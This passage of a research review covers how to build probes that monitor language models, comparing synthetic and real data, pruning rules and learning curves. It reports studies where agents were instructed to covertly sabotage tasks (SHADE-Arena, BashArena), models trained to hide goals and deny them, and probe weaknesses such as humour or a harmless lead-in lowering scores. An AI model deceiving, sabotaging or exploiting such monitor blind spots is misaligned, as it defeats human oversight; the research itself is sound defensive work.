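Research outside probing has tested selection rules more carefully. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which changes the model's own weights, on 10,000 human-labelled examples. Then they replaced up to 500 examples per label with others from the same source, using various rules to choose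 the new ones.

The table shows the change in average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, in percentage points. The last column shows how many labels one of the researchers judged wrong among 50 of the chosen examples. For random choice, it instead shows the error rate in the original training data.

| New examples chosen | Harder datasets | Easier datasets | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the model was least certain about | +1.45 | +0.65 | 24% |
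| Those the model rated most difficult | +0.84 | +0.29 | 16% |
| Those the model got wrong | −0.23 | −1.01 | 54% |
| At random | −0.11 | −0.47 | 4% |

The gains on the harder datasets are small and were not statistically significant with five training runs per rule. With 20 runs, the gain from uncertain examples was significant. The pattern is at least plausible, since the examples the model gets wrong are the hardest, but more than half of their labels seem to be bad.

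These results are only indirect evidence against pruning hard examples. Stacey and colleagues removed random examples to make room for the new ones, so the table compares rules for adding data, not for deleting it.

They also tested a rule for removing synthetic examples with doubtful labels. The model labelled each example eight times, and they kept it only if all eight answers agreed. For long, complex examples, this raised accuracy on the harder datasets by 2.26 points, which is the best support here for a filter like GPT-4o's confidence rule. The result is consistent with the first experiment if difficult examples are worth keeping once someone has checked their labels. However, keeping only the uncertain examples that the model had classified correctly brought no further gain.

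It is uncertain how much of this applies to probes. Fine-tuning on a difficult example can teach a language model a new distinction, but a probe can only reweight fixed activations, so a difficult example helps only if those activations already contain the relevant information. The type of probe also matters, since a difference-of-means probe gives difficult examples no extra weight.

### Pruning against shortcuts in other classifiers

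Mulchandani and Kim propose a pruning method for neural networks that learn spurious correlations. It removes a small set of difficult examples that contain the shortcut, on the theory that the network learns the shortcut mainly from these. This is the least likely of the outside methods to carry over to probes, because it depends on how a network forms features during training, and a probe doesn't form features. Removing a few examples can hardly change a difference-of-means probe. In the earlier worked example, removing 20 of the 950 texts that follow the shortcut would lower the shortcut's correlation with the label only from 0.900 to 0.898.

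Adversarial filtering, which Le Bras and colleagues described in 2020, removes easy examples instead. The method turns each example into a fixed vector. It trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the dataset and records how often they correctly classify each example they weren't trained on. It then deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process.

A developer could run the same procedure on activations with almost no changes, since each of those linear classifiers is in effect a probe. If the shortcut is stronger than the property, the most predictable examples are those in which the two agree, and deleting them weakens the shortcut. But it is hard to know when to stop deleting. Probing works only when a linear classifier can predict the property from the activations, so once the shortcut is gone, the filter starts deleting the clearest examples of the property itself.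 A word-count filter is safer in this respect because it can't detect anything that depends on more than vocabulary, but for the same reason it misses shortcuts in tone or structure.

Last-layer retraining is the method closest to probing. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it for networks that have already learned to rely on a shortcut. The developer freezes the earlier layers and refits only the final linear layer, using data in which each combination of label and shortcut is equally common. Fitting a linear probe on data balanced this way is the same operation, applied to a language model's activations instead of the network's features.

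The match is still not exact, because the earlier layers of such a network were trained on the same task that the final layer performs, so they are likely to represent the property strongly. A language model has not been trained in this way on most properties that developers want to monitor, and lying and harmfulness were among the weakest features in the two-cue experiments described earlier. Balancing also requires the developer to know the shortcut, label every example for it and have enough exceptions to it.

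## Training on synthetic data and testing on real conversations

Pruning starts from a large set of examples, but for many behaviours a developer has almost none. For example, a model may hide its goals only rarely, or nobody may have recorded it doing so. Checkervarty notes that labelled conversations are scarce for the properties developers most want to monitor, so the usual solution is to have a language model write them.

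Privacy is another reason to train on synthetic data. The interpretability company Goodfire built a detector of personal information for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and could train it only on synthetic data because it was not allowed to use customer data. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, probes that read sparse-autoencoder features generalized to real data much better than other probes, though this is Goodfire's account of its own product.

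### Writing the high-stakes messages

To avoid the telltale words in GPT-4o's first attempts, McKenzie and colleagues split the work into steps.

GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each request named a topic, the kind of people involved and what the stakes should depend on. For example, one request named the environment as the topic, teachers and students as the people, and permanent harm as what the stakes should depend on. In the high-stakes situation, a class found dead fish on a beach and traced them to a chemical plant dumping waste. In the low-stakes one, a class was losing interest in its composting project.

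GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, with the same tone, language, length and style requested for both. Here the tone was "vulnerable", so one writer pleads for ways to gather evidence against the plant, and the other is an anxious teacher hoping to revive the students' enthusiasm. A probe can't distinguish the two messages by detecting anxiety, but it could still use their subject matter.

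After filtering, the dataset had about 8,000 messages of about 20 to 200 words, in four tones and five styles. About 61% were in English and the rest in Hindi, German or French. When the researchers trained a probe on one tone, language, length or style and tested it on the others, its accuracy barely changed. But that test covers only the differences they had planned. GPT-4o wrote every message as a single turn, whereas a deployed monitor has to work on long exchanges written by many people.

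### Results on six outside datasets

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets. GPT-4o labelled the examples, and the researchers balanced each dataset so that half were high-stakes.

| Dataset | Contents | Mean length (tokens) | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot | 276 | 2,984 |
| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 804 | 734 |
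| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | 604 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 328 | 86 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | 540 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 23 | 1,513 |

The training messages averaged 99 tokens. ToolACE is itself synthetic, so it tests transfer to a different kind of text but not to real conversations.

The researchers compared six ways of combining the tokens. The attention, softmax and mean-pooled probes did best, and about equally well. A probe that used only the last token consistently did badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Two probes that used only the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens nearly matched the best ones on the doctor–patient conversations, where a few specific words may be enough to reveal the stakes.

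The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. It scored about 0.95 on the Anthropic conversations and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. The researchers had used separate samples from the first four datasets during development, partly to choose the attention probe, so only Mental Health and Aya Redteaming were completely new.

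On Mental Health, the probes did worse than almost every language model in the comparison. They gave false alarms on short remarks with no context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on long posts about depression that mixed alarming phrases with optimistic ones. On ToolACE, they missed cases that were high-stakes only because of their setting, such as quoting a stock price for a financial company that is trading on it.

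Hand-written prompts exposed other weaknesses. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes message, as did putting a harmful request after a harmless one, such as planning a three-day trip to Barcelona. Ethical-sounding wording, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering", could also cause the probe to give a wrong score.

### Comparison with language models

As one group of baselines, McKenzie and colleagues finetuned language models on the same synthetic messages. The attention probe beat the two models with 1 billion parameters and Gemma-3-12B, but not Llama-3.1-8B. Finetuning a language model therefore did not reliably give better transfer than fitting a probe. However, the finetuned models' results varied a lot between training runs, and the researchers suspect that better settings would have helped Gemma-3-12B.

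The other baselines were language models prompted to classify the conversation, with no training. The larger ones did better than the probe. For Llama-3.3-70B, the paper gives a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. Both are higher than the score of the probe on the same model's activations, so the probe doesn't recover everything the model can infer when prompted directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures are 0.877 and 0.916. The probe clearly beat this model by the first figure but only tied with it by the second. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.908 when it answered immediately and 0.959 when prompted to reason first.

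The results look weaker at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the best probe caught 43%.

McKenzie and colleagues argue that false-positive rates of 20% to 40% can be acceptable if a flag only triggers a further check, an arrangement that later deployment studies examine. At those rates, the probe would send 2,000 to 4,000 of every 10,000 harmless conversations to the further check.

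### A weaker result on a smaller model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports much worse transfer from the same synthetic data. Its probes were trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations from at most 3,000 of the messages. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages, but were 0.20 to 0.28 lower on the Anthropic conversations. The best probe, a mean-pooled logistic regression, fell from 0.993 to 0.774. The attention probe scored 0.755, compared with about 0.96 for the one McKenzie and colleagues trained on the larger model.

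According to the study, the most plausible reason for the gap is the smaller model. But when McKenzie and colleagues trained an attention probe on the same small model, it averaged 0.887 across their six datasets, only 0.029 below their probe on the large one. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The weaker probes were also trained on fewer messages, used a different rule for choosing the layer, and ignored the formatting tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which matter. A developer would not have noticed the problem from scores on synthetic data, because attention probes in both studies scored above 0.99 there.

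### Adding real conversations

A few real examples can make up much of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues further trained a probe, first trained on the synthetic messages, on samples from the development portions of the first four datasets. Training on 32 samples, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe significantly. With more samples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, although the comparison is uneven because the language models were not trained on these samples.

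The synthetic messages still helped when 256 deployment samples were available, as mentioned earlier, but the benefit shrank as the number of samples grew.

Training on the synthetic data first and then on the deployment samples worked slightly better than mixing them. The mixed training set included each deployment sample five times, but 32 samples repeated five times still make up only 2% of a set with 8,000 synthetic messages. Training on the deployment samples last probably gave them more influence.

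Even 32 samples may be hard to collect. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes, a developer would have to label about 1,600 random ones to find 16 high-stakes examples. Labelling only conversations that the existing probe scores highly would take less work, but it would leave out the high-stakes conversations the probe misses, which are the most useful for training it.

Checkervarty compared real and generated examples more directly, using the three properties from the filtering study: high stakes, harmful replies and instruction-following. The test sets for each property cover several kinds of conversation. For each kind, Checkervarty trained some probes on samples from the test set's source and others on examples a language model wrote to match a description of that kind. The table shows the typical AUROC that each type of probe approached as the number of training examples grew.

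| Property | Same source as the test | Generated to match |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Harmful reply | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Instruction-following | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Generating more examples of the same kind did not close the gap for instruction-following. Checkervarty concludes that the language models had not reproduced those kinds of conversation accurately.

Part of the advantage of same-source data may come from quirks it shares with the test set. In one of the instruction-following sets, for example, every bad reply in both the training samples and the test is a refusal built from a template. A probe can get a near-perfect score by recognising the template, without learning much about whether a reply follows an instruction.

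### One model as author and labeller

GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes training messages and labelled both the training and test data. The probes might therefore have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, which would inflate their test scores. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and defend their results mainly with the manual check described earlier, in which the human raters agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of examples and with each other on 78%.

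It may seem odd that people agreed more with GPT-4o than with each other, but independent mistakes would produce this pattern. If each rater matches GPT-4o 87% of the time and the two raters' disagreements with it are unrelated, they agree with each other whenever both match it or both differ from it:

$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$$

This is almost exactly the observed rate. If the raters had shared an idea of high stakes that differed from GPT-4o's, they would have tended to reject the same labels and so agreed with each other more often. The check therefore gives some evidence against a large systematic error in GPT-4o's labels. The evidence is limited because the raters were the researchers, they looked at only 20 examples per dataset, and the margin of error on their agreement with each other was about 14 points.

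GPT-4o's labels also get some support from the prompted Llama model, which was not trained on them but ranked the conversations in close agreement with them. GPT-4o's standard for high stakes is therefore not peculiar to that model, although language models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. Language models do sometimes disagree, as when Claude Opus 5 audited the contested ToolACE labels and rejected about a fifth of them.

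McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the stakes labels were associated with deceptive behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, which would suggest that the labels were useful for monitoring. Higher stakes were associated with more deception in two datasets and with less in a third, where the model could hide possible rule violations from an auditor. Two other datasets showed no clear relationship.

Even if GPT-4o's labels are reasonable, using them for both training and testing makes the test easier than deployment, where the labels may come from a different source. The answer-reliability probes of Stacey and colleagues did much worse when the training and test labels came from different methods, even on the same dataset. A company whose own staff decide which conversations are high-stakes should therefore expect a score lower than 0.916, unless their judgements match GPT-4o's.

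### Starting from a handful of real examples

A developer who has caught a model misbehaving once or twice may have a few real positive examples and thousands of ordinary conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this situation by training probes on one to ten positive examples and many more negative ones. The spam probe had 1,750 legitimate emails, and the honesty probe had 340 honest answers. For comparison, they also trained probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

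Using all the negative examples raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. The detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

A difference-of-means probe shows why extra negatives help and why the benefit is limited. If the activations vary equally in both classes, the squared random error in the probe's direction is proportional to

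$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.40. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 reduces it to 0.20, but even an unlimited supply would reduce it no further, because the remaining error comes from the five positives. With 100 positives, extra negatives still halve the error, but it is already so small that halving it makes little difference.

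The extra negatives didn't clearly help on new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. The extra legitimate emails may have taught the probes more about what separates spam from normal messages in that email collection.

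### Generating more positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim then tried generating more spam examples with a language model, which they call upsampling. They gave GPT-4o-mini all the real spam emails in the training set, along with any it had already generated, and asked for five new ones that differed in structure. A program rejected batches that contained exact duplicates or the wrong number of emails.

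For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives in this way worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, tripling the number of positives worked slightly better.

Performance often fell when generated emails brought the total number of positives to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, especially when there were very few real ones. At 20 times, 95% of the positive examples come from GPT-4o-mini while all the negatives are real emails, so the generator's style becomes a strong shortcut for telling the two classes apart.

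The effect depended on the type of probe. Probes that compare a text with the average activation of each class got much worse, perhaps because the generated emails shifted the spam average towards their own style. Linear probes improved a little and then levelled off. Sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving even with 10 and 20 times as many positive examples. On text messages, three to five times as many positive examples tended to help, but larger amounts gave no consistent benefit.

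When the researchers read the generated emails, they found that some were very similar. The program compared texts word for word, so it couldn't detect an email that repeated an earlier one with a few changes. Twenty such emails may add little more information than one, but they count twenty times in training.

Spam is also a favourable case for this method, because the researchers kept only emails that the probed model classified correctly when asked, which removed many of the hard ones. They did not try upsampling on the honesty task, where a generated answer would not come from the probed model.

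### Examples that nobody can check

Anyone can tell from the text whether a generated email is spam. People can usually also tell whether the stakes are high, although the raters disagreed on about a fifth of the examples. Deception is much harder to recognize from the text, because a model can write the same false sentence when it is deceiving its user, playing a role or mistaken.

If a developer asks a language model to write conversations in which an AI system secretly works against its operators, the results may resemble fiction on that theme more than anything a real system would do. Even if the wording were realistic, the text would be off-policy, and a probe trained on it might detect real scheming no better than Hollinsworth and colleagues' detectors detected spontaneous lies.

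Tyagi and Heimersheim raise a more extreme version of the problem. A highly capable misaligned model might be the only system able to produce realistic examples of its own misalignment, and its developers could not easily check the quality or variety of those examples. If the model can barely produce the behaviour, it may also generate many near-copies, as GPT-4o-mini did with spam.

Checkervarty could measure how far the generated instruction-following examples fell short only because there were real ones to compare them with. A developer with no confirmed case of a behaviour can test a probe only on other generated or staged examples. If these all misrepresent the behaviour in the same way, the probe could pass every test and still miss the first real case.

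## How many examples and how many kinds of data a probe needs

A developer who can collect only a few hundred training examples has to choose between more examples of each kind of conversation and more kinds of conversation. The usual advice is to collect more kinds, partly because of a 2024 study of truth probes.

### Ten examples or eight hundred

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether one linear boundary could separate correct from incorrect answers across many tasks. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained probes on 41 of them and tested the probes on the other eight. The test datasets came from three tasks absent from the training data: answering factual questions, summarising articles and completing short passages. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat.

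A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly. Its accuracy on the eight test datasets was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on all 41 datasets raised that accuracy to 69%, or 70% for a difference-of-means probe. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%.

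Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added tasks, but the number of examples per dataset hardly mattered. Ten did about as well as 800.

The probe in that study was trained on 410 examples, ten from each of 41 datasets, and the method used another 100 validation examples per dataset to choose which parts of the model to read. The study therefore shows that a probe can work with few examples per dataset when it is trained on many datasets, which is a weaker claim than that a probe can learn truth from ten examples in total.

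Training on many kinds of data still left the logistic-regression probe less accurate than when its training data included examples from the test dataset itself, which brought it to 79%. The largest difference was on XSum, a dataset of news article summaries, where accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Some of that rise may come from the probe detecting which summaries a language model wrote, because the false summaries were model-written and the true ones came from the original dataset.

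### Learning curves for three properties

Checkervarty, whose null result on filtering appeared earlier, asked what determines how much depth a probe needs for the same three properties: high stakes, harmful replies and instruction-following. The study has fourteen test sets, each with a different kind of conversation, and 6,462 conversations in total.

The four high-stakes sets are among the six that McKenzie and colleagues used. The four harmful-reply sets include everyday dilemmas and dangerous requests. Each of the six instruction-following sets contains a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again instead of the current one.

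Four language models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra) each wrote 600 training examples per property from each of two prompts. The general prompt defined the property and gave one example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained softmax probes on between 10 and 590 of these examples, usually with eight random draws at each size. The main model probed was Gemma-3-27B.

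With detailed prompts, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered the AUROC of high-stakes probes by 0.007 to 0.024, depending on which model wrote the data. The drop was 0.013 to 0.055 for harmful-reply probes and 0.076 to 0.208 for instruction-following probes.

To compare curves that start and finish at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each one with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

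where A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve is heading for, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size is m. When n equals m, the fraction becomes (U − L)/2, so the probe has made half of its eventual improvement.

The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. Few developers would stop at half the improvement, and reaching 90% of it takes 9^(1/k) times as many examples. If k is 2, that is three times as many, or 66 examples for the first two properties and 492 for instruction-following.

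The half-gain size depended much more on the property than on how the data was made. Across 383 curves, the test set explained 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, and most of that came from differences between the three properties. The generator, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. About half of the variance was unexplained, and among the instruction-following sets, the generator mattered about as much as the test set.

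The pattern was similar on three other models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.2-1B, except that probes on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, barely learned instruction-following. It also appeared when Checkervarty replaced the generated examples with real ones from the same sources as the test sets. Training on 80 real examples instead of the largest available number lowered scores by 0.020 for harmful replies, 0.058 for high-stakes and 0.180 for instruction-following.

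### Whether one kind of conversation covers another

Instruction-following might need more data simply because its test sets cover six kinds of conversation and the others cover four. To check this, Checkervarty made three versions of the same training set for each test set. The first had only the test set's kind of conversation, the second had every kind, and the third had every kind except the test set's.

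Comparing the three learning curves gives two statistics. R is the half-gain size of the whole set divided by the half-gain size of the matching kind alone:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{whole}}}{m_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose there are K equally common kinds of data. If an example of one kind is equally useful for every other kind, a mixed example is as useful as a matching one and R is 1. If an example is useful only for its own kind, only one mixed example in K helps, so the developer needs K times as many and R is K. R can exceed K if training on the other kinds makes the probe worse on the target kind.

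G is the improvement a probe gets from the set without the matching kind of conversation, divided by the improvement it gets from the whole set. If G is 0.95, a developer who forgot to include that kind would still get 95% of the improvement.

| Property | Training examples | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, whole set | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
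| High stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 |
| Instruction-following | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 |

These values are all medians, so R is not exactly the ratio of the two columns before it. The half-gain sizes are lower than 22 and 164 partly because these curves start at 2 examples instead of 10.

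With matching examples only, the three properties need similar amounts of data. On generated data, the half-gain size for instruction-following is about 1.6 times that of the other two properties, compared with nearly 10 times for the whole set. On real data, it is about 1.7 times with matching examples and 4.3 times for the whole set. Checkervarty concludes that instruction-following needs more data mostly because of poor coverage, meaning that learning to recognise one failure to follow instructions does little to help a probe recognise the others.

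The real examples give better evidence for this than the generated ones. On generated instruction-following data, the curves for the matching kind approach the AUROC of 0.84 mentioned earlier, while those for the whole set approach 0.97. The half-gain size tends to be smaller when a curve approaches a lower level, which inflates R. With real examples, both curves approach 1.00, and R is still 4.7.

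The claim that every kind takes about ten matching examples is less well supported. Checkervarty also generated datasets that were each written for a single test set. In these datasets, the half-gain size was 77 for one of the two sets in which the model answers an earlier question, 211 for the other, and 178 for one of the harmful-reply sets. These kinds seem hard to learn even without mixing.

The result also depends on how researchers divide a property into kinds. The high-stakes sets differ mainly in setting, whereas each instruction-following set contains its own type of mistake. A high-stakes benchmark built around separate types of harm might show less overlap. Checkervarty replies that the direction between the two class averages varies across kinds by about the same amount for all three properties. But as with the truth probes described earlier, probes with nearly perpendicular directions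 can still classify each other's examples well, so this doesn't show how similar the kinds are in practice.

### Estimating the need in advance

Calculating R takes many learning curves and a labelled test set. Checkervarty proposes estimating it from a third statistic, T, which is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the other kinds in the same training set. The rule is

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

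The estimate changes linearly with T. If T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and the estimate is 1. If T is 0.5, a probe trained on one kind performs at chance on the others and the estimate is K. For instruction-following with generated examples, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so the estimate is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0.

| Property | Training examples | K | T | Estimated R | Measured R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
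| High stakes | Generated | 4 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| High stakes | Real | 4 | 0.87 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 4 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmful reply | Real | 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 6 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Instruction-following | Real | 6 | 0.59 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The rule ranks the properties correctly and does well on real examples. Its largest error is for generated instruction-following data. This matters because a developer with no real examples can calculate T only on generated ones. The rule predicts a half-gain size of 33 examples for this data (the estimate of 3.0 times the matching-kind half-gain size of 11), but the measured size was 117. Language models may write examples of different kinds in a similar way, which would make the kinds look more interchangeable than they are.

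For individual test sets, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R in twelve of fourteen cases with real examples and eight of thirteen with generated ones. Most values of R lie in a narrow range, so guessing 2.5 for every test set would have done almost as well, succeeding in eleven of the real cases and seven of the generated ones. However, nobody would have known to choose 2.5 beforehand. T also doesn't predict which instruction-following sets need the most data. It is more useful for deciding whether a property needs tens or hundreds of examples than for setting an exact number.

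A developer with no real labelled examples would also have to change the procedure slightly, because Checkervarty used real labelled examples from the test sets' sources to decide when to stop training each probe, even when measuring T on generated data.

The single-author study covers only three properties, so the link between coverage and the amount of data needed rests on few cases. The fits are also uncertain, with the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanning more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves that rose at all. Another 68 curves were too flat to have a half-gain size. Of these, 49 came from instruction-following sets that never got the probe above chance, so the median of 164 leaves out some of the worst failures.

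### What raises the final score

Adding more examples of the same kind cannot raise a probe's performance above the plateau of its learning curve. To raise the plateau, a developer usually has to change what the examples contain.

Describing the target conversations in the prompt helped most where the general prompt left the most room for improvement. With 590 examples, the detailed prompt raised AUROC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators, but by 0.03 for Nemotron. The gains were 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes and at most 0.03 for harmful replies. The choice of prompt explained almost none of the variance in the half-gain size, however.

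Checkervarty then had Claude Opus 5 read six of the test sets and write five generation prompts for each. AUROC differed by as much as 0.23 between prompts for the same test set, and data from the best prompt matched or beat every earlier training set. Among prompts that closely followed the target conversations, the half-gain size differed by no more than about a factor of 1.2 where Checkervarty could measure it. Claude had read the test examples, so these scores show what is possible with very good knowledge of the target data.

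Adding examples that the probe gets wrong also improved its final performance. After ten rounds of red-teaming by language models that knew which kinds of conversation were in the test sets, AUROC had risen by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. Some of this gain probably came from having more data, since each probe began with only 50 examples. Red-teaming never beat the best set generated without it. For instruction-following, about 250 red-teamed examples did as well as 170 to 350 examples from the detailed prompt, so red-teaming didn't clearly reduce the number of examples needed.

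Writing data for one test set did reduce the amount needed. Using a short description of a single kind of conversation cut the median half-gain size for instruction-following from about 100 to 38. This fits the coverage explanation, since every example then matches the target. But the short descriptions left out details that some labels depended on, and final scores on four of the fourteen test sets were 0.08 to 0.23 lower than with the detailed prompt.

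### A large collection of lies

*Telling FIBS*, discussed earlier, reports the largest test of scale. Its dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Each family contains up to 8,000 transcripts with the same source or setting.

About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an answer added. "Yes" is true if the first reply was honest and a lie if it was deceptive, and the reverse holds for "No". When all four combinations of reply and answer are equally common, neither the honesty of the first reply nor the final answer alone predicts the label, so a probe has to detect whether the final answer matches what happened.

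Another 18% contain lies that language models told in deception games, under instructions or pressure to lie, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved badly. The researchers added off-policy transcripts to these families so that a probe could not separate lies from honest answers by recognising who wrote them. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting what a software tool had returned. The dataset has equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts and controls for their length. Using Claude Fable 5's judgements as the reference, the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

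They trained four types of probe on up to nine models and tested them on agents committing sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, an agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, such as sending someone's money to the wrong account. BashArena uses the same setup with system administration tasks. After each step, they appended a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for "No" and "Yes".

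On SHADE-Arena, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, a language model that reads the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, the best probe scored 0.980 and the best text monitor 0.976 when the agent was the largest Qwen model, and 0.991 and 0.978 when the agent was Kimi K3. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set the thresholds for this rate using the harmless steps in the test, which a developer would not have before deployment.

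The agents sabotaged their tasks because they were instructed to in the system prompt, so a probe might detect only that instruction. However, the harmless examples included the steps that each saboteur took before starting its secret task. For the largest Qwen model, a detector that recognised only the instruction would have an AUROC of about 0.83, so the probes must have detected something more. The test still gives little evidence about how well probes detect sabotage that nobody requested.

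The other test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The main probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that secretly assumed the user's gender. It scored 0.63 on a model that answered maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and 0.93 when the conversation included an example of that behaviour.

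The probe did about as well here as asking the model directly. When the researchers appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", the median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Both methods may fail when the model doesn't represent the hidden goal as its own.

### Variety or volume

To test how the amount of data matters, the researchers trained probes on between 3,000 and about 153,000 transcripts. The smaller training sets drew equally from all 28 families, while the largest used every available transcript. Scores on SHADE-Arena were still rising at the largest size. Going from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised the average AUROC for all twelve combinations of probe and model, and nine of the increases were statistically clear.

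Most of these increases were between 0.002 and 0.010, with one outlier of 0.175. Even a small increase can matter when the score is already high, because going from 0.980 to 0.987 removes about a third of the misranked pairs. But quadrupling the dataset is a lot of work for such a gain. The extra data may also not be the only cause. Each probe made a single pass through its training set, so a probe with 153,000 transcripts had about four times as many training updates as one with 39,000. Some of the probes with fewer transcripts might have improved just by training for longer on the same data.

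To test variety separately, the researchers fixed the number of transcripts and changed how many families they came from. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a clear loss. Nearly all the gains occurred with 6,000 transcripts, and most of those were over a single family. At that size, adding families raised AUROC by 0.016 to 0.049 for the linear and MLP probes. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

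FIBS suggests that volume matters more than variety, but only once a training set already has several families. It therefore may not contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that variety helped and volume did not. No family was large enough to supply 39,000 transcripts, so the experiment could not compare one family with many at that size. The results for 3,000 transcripts varied too much to show whether variety matters most when data is scarce.

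The 28 families are also less varied than they may seem, because 19 of them end with the same type of follow-up question, as does the sabotage test. The probe can therefore make much the same comparison in every family and in the test, whether the conversation is about medicine or computer code. In Checkervarty's terms, the families may cover each other well and have an R close to 1, although nobody has measured it. The datasets that Liu and colleagues used had no common format, and a probe trained on one of them scored close to chance on the rest.

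The two studies also cover different training-set sizes. Most of the clear evidence in FIBS that more data helps comes from the step from 39,000 to 153,000 examples, while Liu and colleagues went from about 410 to at most 32,800. Their accuracies were also around 70%, where a difference of half a point would be hard to notice.

Other experiments suggest that pooling sources does not always improve on the best one. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all their truth datasets only roughly matched the best single-dataset probe on each. Checkervarty compared 50 examples from each of the four generators combined with 50 from one generator. For high-stakes probes, the combined set beat the best single generator on all four test sets, and average AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.939 as the pool grew from one generator to four. The larger number of examples probably can't explain that rise alone,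 because going from 30 to 350 examples from a single generator raised AUROC by only about 0.065 on average.

For harmful replies, pooling made little difference. For instruction-following, the combined set did worse than Llama's examples alone on four of the six test sets, despite being four times as large. The pooled examples came from more models, but all were generated with the general prompt, which had no instructions to cover the missing kinds of conversation.

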